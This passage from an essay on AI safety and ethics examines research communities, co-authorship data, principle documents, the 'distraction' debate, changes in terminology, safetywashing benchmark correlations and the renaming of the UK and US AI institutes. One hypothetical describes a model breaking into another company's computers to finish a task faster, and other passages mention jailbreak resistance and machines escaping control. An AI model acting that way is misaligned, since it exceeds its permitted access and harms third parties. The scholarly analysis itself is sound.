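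Similar faults occur in both kinds of case. A hiring program that marks women down for career breaks has an objective that leaves out something people care about, and so does Russell's controller that gives a town no water. Even Deepak P, who distrusts the term "AI safety", counts a program's rejection of an applicant for reasons tied to race or sex as a harm of misalignment. A method for making machines detect what their objectives omit would help the applicant and might also help prevent a catastrophe.

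On the view that the terms name several problems, the communities disagree about which harms matter most, what counts as evidence and who has to act. A lawyer can demand an employer's records, whereas people who study superintelligence have to reason from theory and from weaker machines. A remedy for the harm that concerns one community can also worsen the harm that concerns another. Allowing only a few closely watched companies to build the most powerful models might make a catastrophe less likely, but it would also give those companies a great deal of power. Making a wage-setting program serve its owner better may reduce what delivery riders earn.

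### One definition for the whole field

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the first view with a definition they call the Safety Conception. Under this definition, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. A study of biased hiring programs therefore belongs to the field as much as a study of superintelligence does.

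They think most researchers would accept the definition if asked, but do not apply it. Much of their evidence consists of statements by people in the field. The Alignment Forum's main stated reason for existing, for example, is that misaligned powerful AIs may pose the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. Some researchers use "AI safety" and "AGI safety" interchangeably. Others treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline of finding and reducing hazards in engineered systems. That definition would exclude philosophical work on whether machines will seek power. Such statements show how people introduce the field, but figures on which projects funders and conferences reject would be better evidence of how they run it.

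Harding and Kirk-Giannini then ask which definition people ought to use. They want one that explains why the field's central projects belong together, and they point out that most technical work does not depend on the size of the harm. A language model produces both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because of the text it learned from. If AI safety covered only catastrophes from future systems, two teams could run the same experiment on such a model, and only the team that mentioned future systems would be doing AI safety.

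They also want a definition that helps reduce harm, so they compare three imaginary research communities. The first ranks projects only by how much harm they are likely to prevent, the second considers only catastrophes from future systems, and the third accepts only engineering methods. They expect the first community to prevent the most harm, because it never rejects a good project for the type of harm it addresses or the method it uses.

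The obvious worry is that a field covering every harm will lose its focus, and that work on catastrophes will suffer. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that this work would still come first if it really prevented the most harm, although they suspect that it would not. This is fair as far as it goes, but their ideal community wins largely because they assume it can judge how much harm each project will prevent. Suppose a fund must choose between checking hospital programs, which would save 100 lives, and research that might lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With about eight billion people alive, the research is worth

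8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000 lives,

or 80 times as much as the checks. If it lowers the chance by only one in a billion, it is worth 8 lives and the checks win easily. Nobody can measure which figure is right, and the communities disagree about exactly this sort of figure. A shared definition would make them argue about it in the same room, which might be an improvement.

The definition would not require ethics and safety researchers to do everything together. Doctors all aim to reduce illness, yet heart surgeons hold their own conferences because few of them could usefully judge a paper on malaria. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want both kinds of research to appear at the same conferences, and want companies to stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. These may be good ideas, but they do not follow from the definition.

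The definition also omits concerns that matter greatly to people who speak of Responsible AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point this out in reply to the complaint that it is too broad to mean anything. It mostly excludes questions about power and legitimacy, as well as much work on accountability, which seeks justice for people whom AI has already harmed. For example, a rejected applicant who wants an explanation is not asking anyone to prevent a harm. So even the most inclusive definition of AI safety leaves out at least one problem, which is how people should answer for what AI has done.

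### Who writes papers with whom

If everyone were working on one problem, we might expect researchers to move freely between the communities. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked at who had written papers together. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that matched at least one of their 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". Many of these papers were irrelevant, so Roytburg and Miller had a language model judge from each title and abstract whether the paper was mainly about AI safety or AI ethics. That left 6,442 papers.

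Roytburg and Miller classed a paper as pure safety if it matched only safety keywords and as pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords. The two groups were almost equal, at 2,874 and 2,959 papers, and only 609 papers (9.5%) were mixed. They then scored each author by the keywords in their papers and drew a network linking people who had written a paper together. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of the links joined people in the same community.

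Sociologists call this homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. The figure means little until one knows what chance would produce. Every tie has two ends, and if safety researchers are at a share p of the ends, random pairing would put

p² + (1 − p)²

of the ties inside a community. In the study, 73.5% of safety researchers' ties and 68.2% of ethics researchers' ties stayed inside their own community. Those percentages imply that p is about 0.55, so chance alone would give about 51%. The observed figure is far higher.

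But the method produces some of this homophily. When two people write a paper together, its keywords count towards both their scores. If Ana and Ben write a paper about reward hacking, both become more like safety researchers in the data. An author with only safety keywords can't be tied to an author with only ethics keywords, because their joint paper would give at least one of them a keyword from the other list. Any tie between the communities must therefore involve someone who has used both vocabularies. Such people made up 51% of the authors with two or more papers, so the two groups were probably not sealed off from each other.

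Roytburg and Miller also drew a network of papers, linking any two that shared an author. This is better evidence, since two papers by the same person need not share any keywords. In this network, 71.2% of the links connected papers in the same community, compared with about 52% expected by chance. The separation is real but weaker, and fewer than half of the safety papers' links (46.5%) were to other safety papers.

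Sorting by keyword would also find two communities even if both studied the same problem in different words. "Interpretability" is on the safety list and "algorithmic audit" is on the ethics list, but a researcher who examines a lender's program to find out why it rejects applicants could use either term.

The paper's abstract also says that 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the links between the communities, but the detailed results are about authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so nearly all of this concentration comes from a few very well-connected authors rather than from a division between the two fields. Their figures on distance are also mixed. Chains of up to five ties connect 16.9% of safety-ethics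 pairs, which is less than the 21.5% that random labels would give but more than the 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers.

The results show that people who use the same vocabulary tend to write papers together. The same is probably true of specialists in translation and specialists in image recognition, whose separation isn't considered a schism. Roytburg and Miller think the barriers are more social than intellectual, because the subjects overlap so much. Their view is therefore closer to the idea of a single problem than their use of the word "schism" suggests.

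### The same words in 84 documents

Organisations that publish principles seem to agree far more than researchers do. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) analysed 84 AI ethics documents, including the Montréal Declaration, the European guidelines, the Future of Life Institute's principles and OpenAI's charter. No principle appeared in all of them, but five appeared in more than half.

| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Where they differ |
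|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Whether to disclose the source code, the use of data, the system's limits or something else |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Whether to rely on technical standards, rights of appeal or a more diverse workforce |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | Whether to avoid harm at all costs or weigh risks against benefits |
| Responsibility | 60 | Whether developers, institutions or a whole industry must answer, and whether a machine ever could |
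| Privacy | 47 | Whether to protect it by technical means, by more research or by law |

The documents often mention "responsible AI" but rarely define responsibility. They also disagree about who should benefit from AI. Company documents tend to mention customers, while others mention society, humanity or "all sentient creatures". Some recommendations conflict. For example, larger and more varied datasets may make a program less biased, but people who control their own data may refuse to supply it.

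The agreement depends partly on how the reviewers sorted the words. Jobin and colleagues put explainability, disclosure and communication under transparency, and put safety and security under non-maleficence. Broad headings like these make documents look alike. Separate keyword lists have the opposite effect on researchers, making them look divided. Later reviewers used other samples and headings. According to *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025), a review of 200 guidelines found 17 principles, and a much smaller review found 22.

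That smaller review is *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), in which Hagendorff compared 22 guidelines. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2022) reports that Hagendorff found no discussion of artificial general intelligence in them. That must be a slight overstatement, since one of the documents came from OpenAI, whose charter is almost entirely about artificial general intelligence. But if most of the guidelines left the subject out, we can't tell from their agreement whether people who fear extinction have the same problem in mind. Governments have since shown a similar pattern. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) describes one region whose countries share broad ethical values but differ in their practical goals.

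### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors on the "stochastic parrots" paper replied that the harms were already happening and came from the people and companies deploying these systems. In May, leading scientists and the heads of AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Nature* responded in June with an editorial against talk of an AI "doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its claim that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive."

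Politicians took up the dispute that November, when Britain held an AI Safety Summit. Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, and asked, "is that not existential for her?" Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, interprets this as a question about whose safety people mean.

Some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had made the charge of distraction before the quarrel began. The charge is serious because money, talent and legislators' time are limited. A company may well prefer a debate about hypothetical machines, which makes its products sound powerful, to one about its present conduct, which could lead to lawsuits. Meanwhile, the people AI harms today, who are often poor or from minorities, have to wait. Roytburg and Miller call this "deferred justice".

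*Big bang, low bar* answers with the risk-management principle that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Like the insurance argument of 2015, this principle supports some work on extinction risk but doesn't settle how much. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes through each step in the charge of distraction, including the claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment. It replies that ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear, and that even if the talk did attract money, that money need not have come at the expense of work on present harms.

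*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about existential risk, others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes and, in the later experiments, the likelihood and impact of each. Those who read about existential risk rated AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which participants throughout considered more likely than existential catastrophe.

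One exception came in the second experiment, where headlines about existential risk lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of tests, this narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. In the third experiment, which was larger, the rating rose slightly, but the rise could easily have been chance. Hoes and Gilardi are therefore justified in saying they found no consistent distraction.

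The experiments tested whether a few headlines change what a reader worries about. Unlike a reader, who can worry about two things at once, a foundation cannot spend the same money on two projects. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Evidence about institutions is much thinner. Deepak P notes that the first draft of the EU's AI Act, in 2021, mostly referred to the safety of people, whereas in a December 2023 press release, the European Parliament promised that AI itself would be "safe". He sees this as a sign that the new enthusiasm for AI safety was drawing attention away from less visible harms. But his evidence here is one phrase in a press release, and the Act kept its rules on hiring programs.

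### Attempts to join the communities

Some people have tried to use "safety" as a common term. Wang calls it a boundary object, meaning something that different groups can cooperate over without agreeing on exactly what it is. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered issues from civil rights to biological weapons under the heading of safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Sharing the term becomes difficult when somebody has to write a test for safety. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights counted discrimination as a failure of safety, while California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, dealt with mass casualties and very large financial losses. A biased hiring program could have passed the Californian test, and Wang points out that a model that followed the Blueprint could still cause a disaster.

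The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) has both words in its name. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, with Stuart Russell as its first president. Roytburg and Miller presented their study at the second conference, in 2026. They praise the association but note that its call for papers still puts safety and ethics in separate tracks. They want joint tracks that require technical and social scientists to write together, and mixed panels to review the results.

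They also propose tests that a model can pass only by both resisting jailbreaks (attempts to trick it into breaking its rules) and treating different groups of people fairly. Such tests would help show whether the problems are separate. If fixing one fault usually reduces the other, the two probably have a common cause. If fixing one makes the other worse or leaves it unchanged, engineers have two problems to solve. To study the question of distraction, researchers could track funders' budgets and regulators' agendas, starting before 2023, and see whether the funders and regulators that took up extinction cut their work on present harms.

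Researchers could also describe fifty projects in plain words, without "alignment", "fairness" or any other familiar label, and ask people from both communities which projects they would fund and what result they would count as success. Similar answers would suggest that the terms name one problem. If people differed mainly over how likely a catastrophe is, better forecasts could eventually help them agree. But if one group wanted to make a police force's face-recognition program more accurate and the other wanted the police not to have it, they would be trying to solve different problems, even if both called their work AI safety.

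## Why did the preferred terms change?

Between 2000 and 2019, people who wanted AI to turn out well adopted at least six names for that aim. An old name may have described their work badly or put off someone they needed to persuade. Funders, companies or governments may have benefited from a new name. Or the technology may have changed so much that the old name no longer fitted. Documents could confirm or contradict each of these explanations.

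| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The old term was inaccurate | People describe cases where it misled them, and define the new term differently |
| People wanted to win a new audience | They discuss how outsiders will hear a term, and may keep the old one among themselves |
| Funders, companies or governments gained | Those who gain adopt the term early, and it spreads faster than the work it describes |
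| The technology changed | The new term follows a technical advance, and people with no contact adopt it at about the same time |

A change in terms can have more than one cause. The reasons people give for it also call for some caution, because it sounds better to say that a new term is more accurate than that it makes the work easier to fund.

A new name can also change who counts as a member of the field. Sociologists use the term "boundary work", which Thomas Gieryn introduced in 1983, for the ways scientists distinguish science from non-science. One of Gieryn's cases was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who gave two fair descriptions of science that each excluded a group of rivals. He described science as practical and useful when he competed with clergymen for public authority, and as pure knowledge, pursued for its own sake, when he competed with engineers.

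AI researchers do the same. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues distinguished their example of a cleaning robot from the concerns of a "futurist community". According to *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, a researcher who wants to join the Alignment Forum must first earn "significant trust" from its members, and a job in alignment is not enough. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a post on LessWrong, describes how the site's moderators check each newcomer's first contribution against the community's standards. Such rules keep out careless work, but they can also keep out people who would question what the members take for granted.

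### From Friendly AI to alignment

The best evidence about why the preferred terms changed is the 2014 discussion of names, in which people at MIRI and their readers mostly argued about how officials, academics and supporters would react to each proposed name. MIRI wanted to reach a new audience, and the word "Friendly" made that harder.

Accuracy mattered less, although Yudkowsky did argue that "safe" would give people the wrong idea. MIRI defined an "aligned" system as one that reliably pursues beneficial goals, which is close to his 2001 definition of "Friendly". If "Friendly" had been seriously inaccurate, its replacement should have come with a different definition, but Christiano supplied one only later. Money does not explain the choice either, because MIRI chose "alignment" even though Muehlhauser had listed governments' willingness to fund safety as a point in favour of "AGI safety".

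Burden and colleagues date a revolution in machine learning to 2012, when better hardware let researchers train much larger neural networks. This was shortly before the terms changed around 2014, but MIRI's agenda gives little sign that it caused the change. The agenda concentrates on theory, and its example of a circuit that worked as a radio came from artificial evolution, not from a neural network.

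The term "alignment" did not win over academics by itself. Neural networks do help to explain why it later spread, since much of the audience MIRI hoped to win by changing its term arrived only after language models had made the subject hard to ignore. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". She now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic", and applications to one training programme for alignment researchers have risen about twentyfold in three years.

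### "Beneficial" as an additional word

A new audience, in this case the AI profession, again explains the adoption of "beneficial" in 2015. The organisers of the open letter needed a word that people could endorse without agreeing about superintelligence. They evidently found one, since both people who expected an intelligence explosion and people who doubted it signed. Nobody had to give up another term to use it. Musk used it alongside "AI safety", and MIRI kept writing about alignment.

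Russell would add accuracy as a reason, because he thought his field had described its aim wrongly. But he wanted to replace "intelligent" with "beneficial" in that description, not to correct an earlier name for safety research. Musk promised his money only after the letter came out, though the organisers may well have hoped for it, since he had spoken at their conference.

Burden and colleagues think that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the success of neural networks together attracted researchers and money to the subject. This helps explain why such a letter could succeed in 2015 and probably not in 2005, but not why the organisers chose the word "beneficial". The word continued to appear in later descriptions of the field. In 2021, for example, Andrus and colleagues described AI safety as an attempt to make systems "provably beneficial" and not merely optimal.

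### "Responsible" and "trustworthy"

Commercial and political gain explains more of the change between 2017 and 2019. The European expert group hoped to create a "unique brand of AI", and the OECD's 2019 recommendation mentions turning trustworthiness into "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". These statements are good evidence because people rarely admit a commercial motive so openly in a document about ethics. Google published its principles only after its employees had protested.

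Accuracy is one reason to prefer "responsible" to "ethical AI", a popular alternative at the time. "Ethical AI" can suggest a machine that is itself moral, whereas "responsible" directs attention to the people who build and use it, as Dignum came to insist. But "trustworthy" is inaccurate if Metzinger is right that only people can be trustworthy. Technology explains the timing of the change. By 2016 American courts were using risk scores and companies were selling face analysis, so legislators had real products to worry about. They needed a word for what they wanted, but "safe" might have served as well.

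"Trustworthy" also seems to have spread by copying, which none of the four explanations predicts. The White House's main report on AI in 2016 does not use the phrase "trustworthy AI". After the European draft of December 2018, versions of the phrase appear in several American documents, including a 2019 plan from NIST and the executive order of 2020. The G20 used the phrase in June 2019 without defining it. When the EU and the United States declared in 2021 that they intended to develop trustworthy AI, they cited the OECD's principles rather than the EU's own guidelines. Officials writing a strategy quickly can save time by borrowing a phrase nobody objects to. The dates do not prove that the Americans borrowed the phrase from Europe, though, because Bill Gates had already made "trustworthy computing" familiar in 2002.

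These names came into use alongside the older ones, of which only "Friendly AI" has largely gone out of use. The OECD uses "responsible" and "trustworthy" in the same heading, and Zhang and colleagues defined responsible AI by analysing the terms "explainable AI", "trustworthy AI" and "ethical AI". "Machine ethics" is still the name of a research area.

### Counts of the terms

Counting how often each term appears in papers, news and policy documents would test the explanations better than looking at a few documents. If funders caused a change, for example, the new term should become common soon after the money arrives. Nobody seems to have published a count of all the terms from 2000 onwards.

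*Summary of The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that about 14% of AI papers contain at least one of 13 keywords associated with trustworthy AI. Over five years, the number of such papers grew faster than AI research in general. The title refers to a film character who suspects that someone keeps using a word he doesn't understand, and the keywords behind the 14% may likewise not mean what they seem to. The most frequent are "reliability" and "robustness", which engineers used long before anyone spoke of trustworthy AI. CSET also found that a significant minority of the papers on reliability are about using AI to make something else more reliable, as a program might do for a power grid.

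Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco (2024) compared over 322,000 research papers with national documents from five countries, including Australia, Canada and Japan, to see whether researchers and governments mean the same thing by these terms. They did not study which term replaced which. ETO's *Who cares about trust?* reports 29,858 articles from five years in the groups of papers most concerned with trustworthy AI, and about 30,000 English-language articles on AI safety. The definitions overlap, so the same article may appear in both totals. Roytburg and Miller counted papers by community, starting in 2020, when all the terms were already in use.

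Uses of "alignment" in AI safety are hard to count because other fields use the word too. Machine translation researchers have used it for decades for matching the words of a sentence with those of its translation, and biologists align DNA sequences. Databases of academic papers miss most uses of "Friendly AI", because the people who used the term wrote mostly on mailing lists and forums.

### How one community's terms reached companies and governments

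Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues examined the mailing lists' successors in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). They argue that several groups have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its ideas come largely from the study of existential risk and from two related sources, effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with the money and time available. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in such decisions.

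*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography, a type of research based on observing what members of a group ordinarily do. Ahmed and colleagues concentrated on four sites:

- Online forums and career advice bring in newcomers, teach them the community's ideas and direct them to jobs.
- Forecasting gives members dates and probabilities for events such as the arrival of AGI.
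- Research papers turn the community's moral concerns into technical problems.
- Prize competitions pay people to work on questions that the community considers important.

The study describes a hypothetical computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows debates on the forums and takes a job building language models. In her spare time she still reads papers that other members post. She would presumably use words like "alignment" at work, where colleagues who have never visited the forums could pick them up. CITP, the Princeton research centre where the study began, expects the members' ideas to remain part of worldwide discussion of AI because members are spread across companies, universities and policy organisations.

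Money contributed to the change. In 2022 a fund linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX gave grants to many of the community's projects, until FTX went bankrupt later that year. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups concerned with "transformative AI". Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, which makes the article's criticism of the community more credible.

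*Whose Safety?* (2026) argues that the community's idea of catastrophic harm has shaped the safety frameworks that AI companies publish, and that the companies designed these frameworks internally, without democratic deliberation. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy fits both claims.

Ahmed and colleagues make a good case that these routes exist, but this kind of study cannot measure how much influence they carry. In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, Frazier (2024) discusses an AI policy plan from a group of American senators that has a section on guarding against AI's risks but made headlines for its emphasis on innovation. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine other communities in depth. Fairness researchers have prizes, conferences and corporate funders too, so some of what the study describes may be normal for a young field.

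### Gebru and Torres on common origins

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Gebru and Torres, 2024), from the same special issue of First Monday, makes a harsher claim. It argues that a set of overlapping ideologies, descended from the twentieth-century eugenics movement, motivates much of the effort to build AGI, including the effort to build it safely. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, and *TESCREAL*, a page from Gebru's institute, DAIR, dates it to 2023. Gebru and Torres think that many of the eugenicists' prejudices remain widespread among people who want AGI, and that these people use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to "evade accountability".

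Part of this descent is well documented. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both wrote on the Extropians list in the 1990s. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, later became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Other parts of the history fit this account less well. In 1960 Wiener worried about machines escaping control, and Wang quotes his warning about "the dominance of the machine". He reached that view by thinking about checkers programs and factories. Russell put his case in the ordinary terms of AI research. The summary on the educational site Globaia says that not everyone associated with the seven ideologies holds all the views in question, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to them.

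The main objection is that an idea's origin does not decide whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced the statistical concept of correlation, which researchers now use to detect discrimination. If a machine with the wrong goal would resist correction, it would do so no matter who first pointed this out.

But the objection answers only the argument from ancestry. A community's origins can still show which assumptions it has never had to defend, such as whose future it means when it speaks of humanity. Gebru and Torres also make claims about prejudice and evasion today, which depend on evidence about what people now say and do. Their recommendation that researchers work on systems with defined tasks, for which people can develop safety protocols, does not depend on the history. Russell might well accept their point that an all-purpose system is hard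 to specify, though he would answer it differently.

According to *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf make a related complaint in their introduction to the special issue. They suspect that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications. If so, researchers' papers are a poor place to look for evidence that companies gain from a term.

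### Safetywashing

Describing work as "safety" can benefit a company or a researcher. Safetywashing means presenting work that mainly improves capability, or changes little, as progress in safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined the scope for this by testing whether the models that do well on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests, are simply the more capable ones.

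They took 26 chat models and collected their results on 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then combined the 12 results into one capability score, using the statistical direction along which the models differ most. That score accounted for about 71% of the variation. Finally, they compared the models' order on capability with their order on each safety test, using Spearman's rank correlation. If no models tie, this is

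1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models come 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th on capability, and 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th on a safety test. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low.

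| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long passages (a test for research on scalable oversight) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats different groups alike, for example over loans | 33.2% |
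| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists attempts to make it break its rules | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | It lacks knowledge that would help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

A negative figure means that more capable models did worse. Ren and colleagues conclude that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks largely track general capability and the computing power used in training. A company could therefore train a larger model, report a better score on TruthfulQA and announce progress in safety. They complain that Google DeepMind has used part of a bias test called BBQ in this way. The test's designers included that part only for comparison, and its correlation with capability is 76.8%.

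Psychologists use the term "jangle fallacy" for the mistaken belief that two things differ because they have different names. Ren and colleagues think safety research is prone to it for three reasons. People assume that anything a safety team publishes is about safety, companies want to look responsible, and researchers describe their work as safety to get grants. All three are plausible, and the last two support the explanation that people gain from using a term. But correlations between test scores cannot show anybody's motives, and Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the confusion may be unintentional. Transformer uses "safety-washing" differently, to describe companies warning that powerful AI could be catastrophic and then arguing that they must build it before someone worse does.

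An improvement can still be valuable when the correlation is high. If a larger model stops repeating a dangerous medical misconception, fewer patients are harmed, whatever caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues would answer that such problems will shrink as models grow, so safety researchers should work on those that won't. They add that a more capable model may be more truthful but also more useful to someone making a weapon. Their advice about priorities is sound, although their figures come from models available in 2024 and may be different for newer ones.

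The study is itself boundary work. Ren and many of his co-authors belong to the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and they want to define AI safety as research goals measurably separate from general capability progress. They call alignment theory, which has shaped much of the field, "counterproductive" as a guide to research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, by contrast, would count any project that aims to reduce harm from AI. A researcher who tries to protect patients by making a medical model more accurate is working on AI safety by their definition, but probably not by Ren and his colleagues' definition. If she applies to an AI safety fund, her grant may depend on which definition the fund uses.

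## Does changing the name change the work?

A renamed institution is better evidence of whether a name affects research than a single grant application. The institution publishes its tasks, usually keeps much of its staff, and lets anyone compare its work before and after the change. A single application cannot show the effect of a name, because nobody knows what the applicant would have received under a different name. In 2025 Britain and the United States both removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes, and in 2026 the American government tried to replace the term "artificial intelligence" altogether.

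A minister who changes a name usually changes the instructions too, so if the work then changes, the instructions may be the reason. The most useful cases are those in which a body kept the same work after losing the word, or in which officials changed a word and nothing else.

### Britain: from safety to security

The British institute began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, then became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and the AI Safety Institute that November. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflects a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government added a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office and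 said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

Kyle said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, also said that the focus had been on security from the start, as Fortune (2025) reported. Ten days later Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the name reflected "the priorities that they have always focused on". This is mostly true, since the institute had tested models for help with weapons and hacking from its first months. But its February 2024 account of its tests also covered racial bias in image generators, so the government did drop part of the institute's earlier work. Kyle also wrote to the chair of a Commons committee that the change met "public expectations", but he cited no survey.

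He told people who worried about bias that his department dealt with it elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. That programme had started in 2023 with up to £400,000, while the taskforce that became the institute had started with £100 million. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* gives the reaction of Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, had a different objection. It argued that advanced models have security weaknesses of their own, so a government that uses them in defence may make the country less secure.

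The institute continued to support alignment research after dropping the word "safety" from its name. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under control. Kyle had allowed for this work in his statement to Parliament, citing the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, for the possibility that risks will come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. Someone who knew only the new name might have predicted the end of the institute's work on bias, but would have been unlikely to expect a fund for alignment.

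The timing suggests a diplomatic motive as well. Three days before the announcement, at a summit in Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, had said he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Fortune wrote that Kyle struck "a very similar note". The British documents do not mention Washington, but they would be unlikely to do so even if diplomacy was a motive.

### One word for safety and security

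Engineers usually use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against people who mean harm. A chatbot that invents a dangerous dose of a child's medicine has a safety problem, while a bank's chatbot that a thief can trick into revealing a customer's balance has a security problem. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" made a similar distinction in 2016 by covering accidents and not misuse. By this usage, the British institute's new name describes most of its tasks better than the old one did.

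The distinction is less helpful when the attacker is a model. Suppose a model breaks into another company's computers because that is the quickest way to finish a task. The break-in is both an accident on the part of the model's maker and an attack on the other company.

Chinese (*anquan*), German (*Sicherheit*) and Spanish (*seguridad*) usually use one word for both safety and security. Translated word for word into Chinese, Britain's "AI Safety Institute" and "AI Security Institute" are the same name, so a Chinese newspaper reporting the change would have had to explain the English words. The title of China's 2024 AI Safety Governance Framework could equally be translated with "Security", and the document covers both faulty models and the misuse of models.

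### The United States: standards and innovation

On 3 June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick explained the change by saying that for too long "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and that innovators would no longer be limited by such standards. This was an odd complaint about the institute, which had no power to censor or regulate anybody and tested companies' models by agreement.

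The US Department of Commerce did not use the word "safety" in its list of tasks for CAISI. The centre would still write voluntary guidance, make agreements with companies and test models for dangerous abilities. It would also compare American systems with those of "adversaries", look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign systems, and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

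When testing for national security threats, the centre would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. That phrase may matter more than the name. Testers can show that a model writes working attack code, but not that a future superintelligence would resist correction. Kyle's statement had left room for risks whose extent nobody yet knows, and the American statement did not clearly do so.

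People disagreed at once about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), writing from Harvard, said the new name marked "a deeper change in national priorities", from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the body's main role as "more or less the same". MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, also said the core mission was continuing, and credited support from both parties, industry groups and the public.

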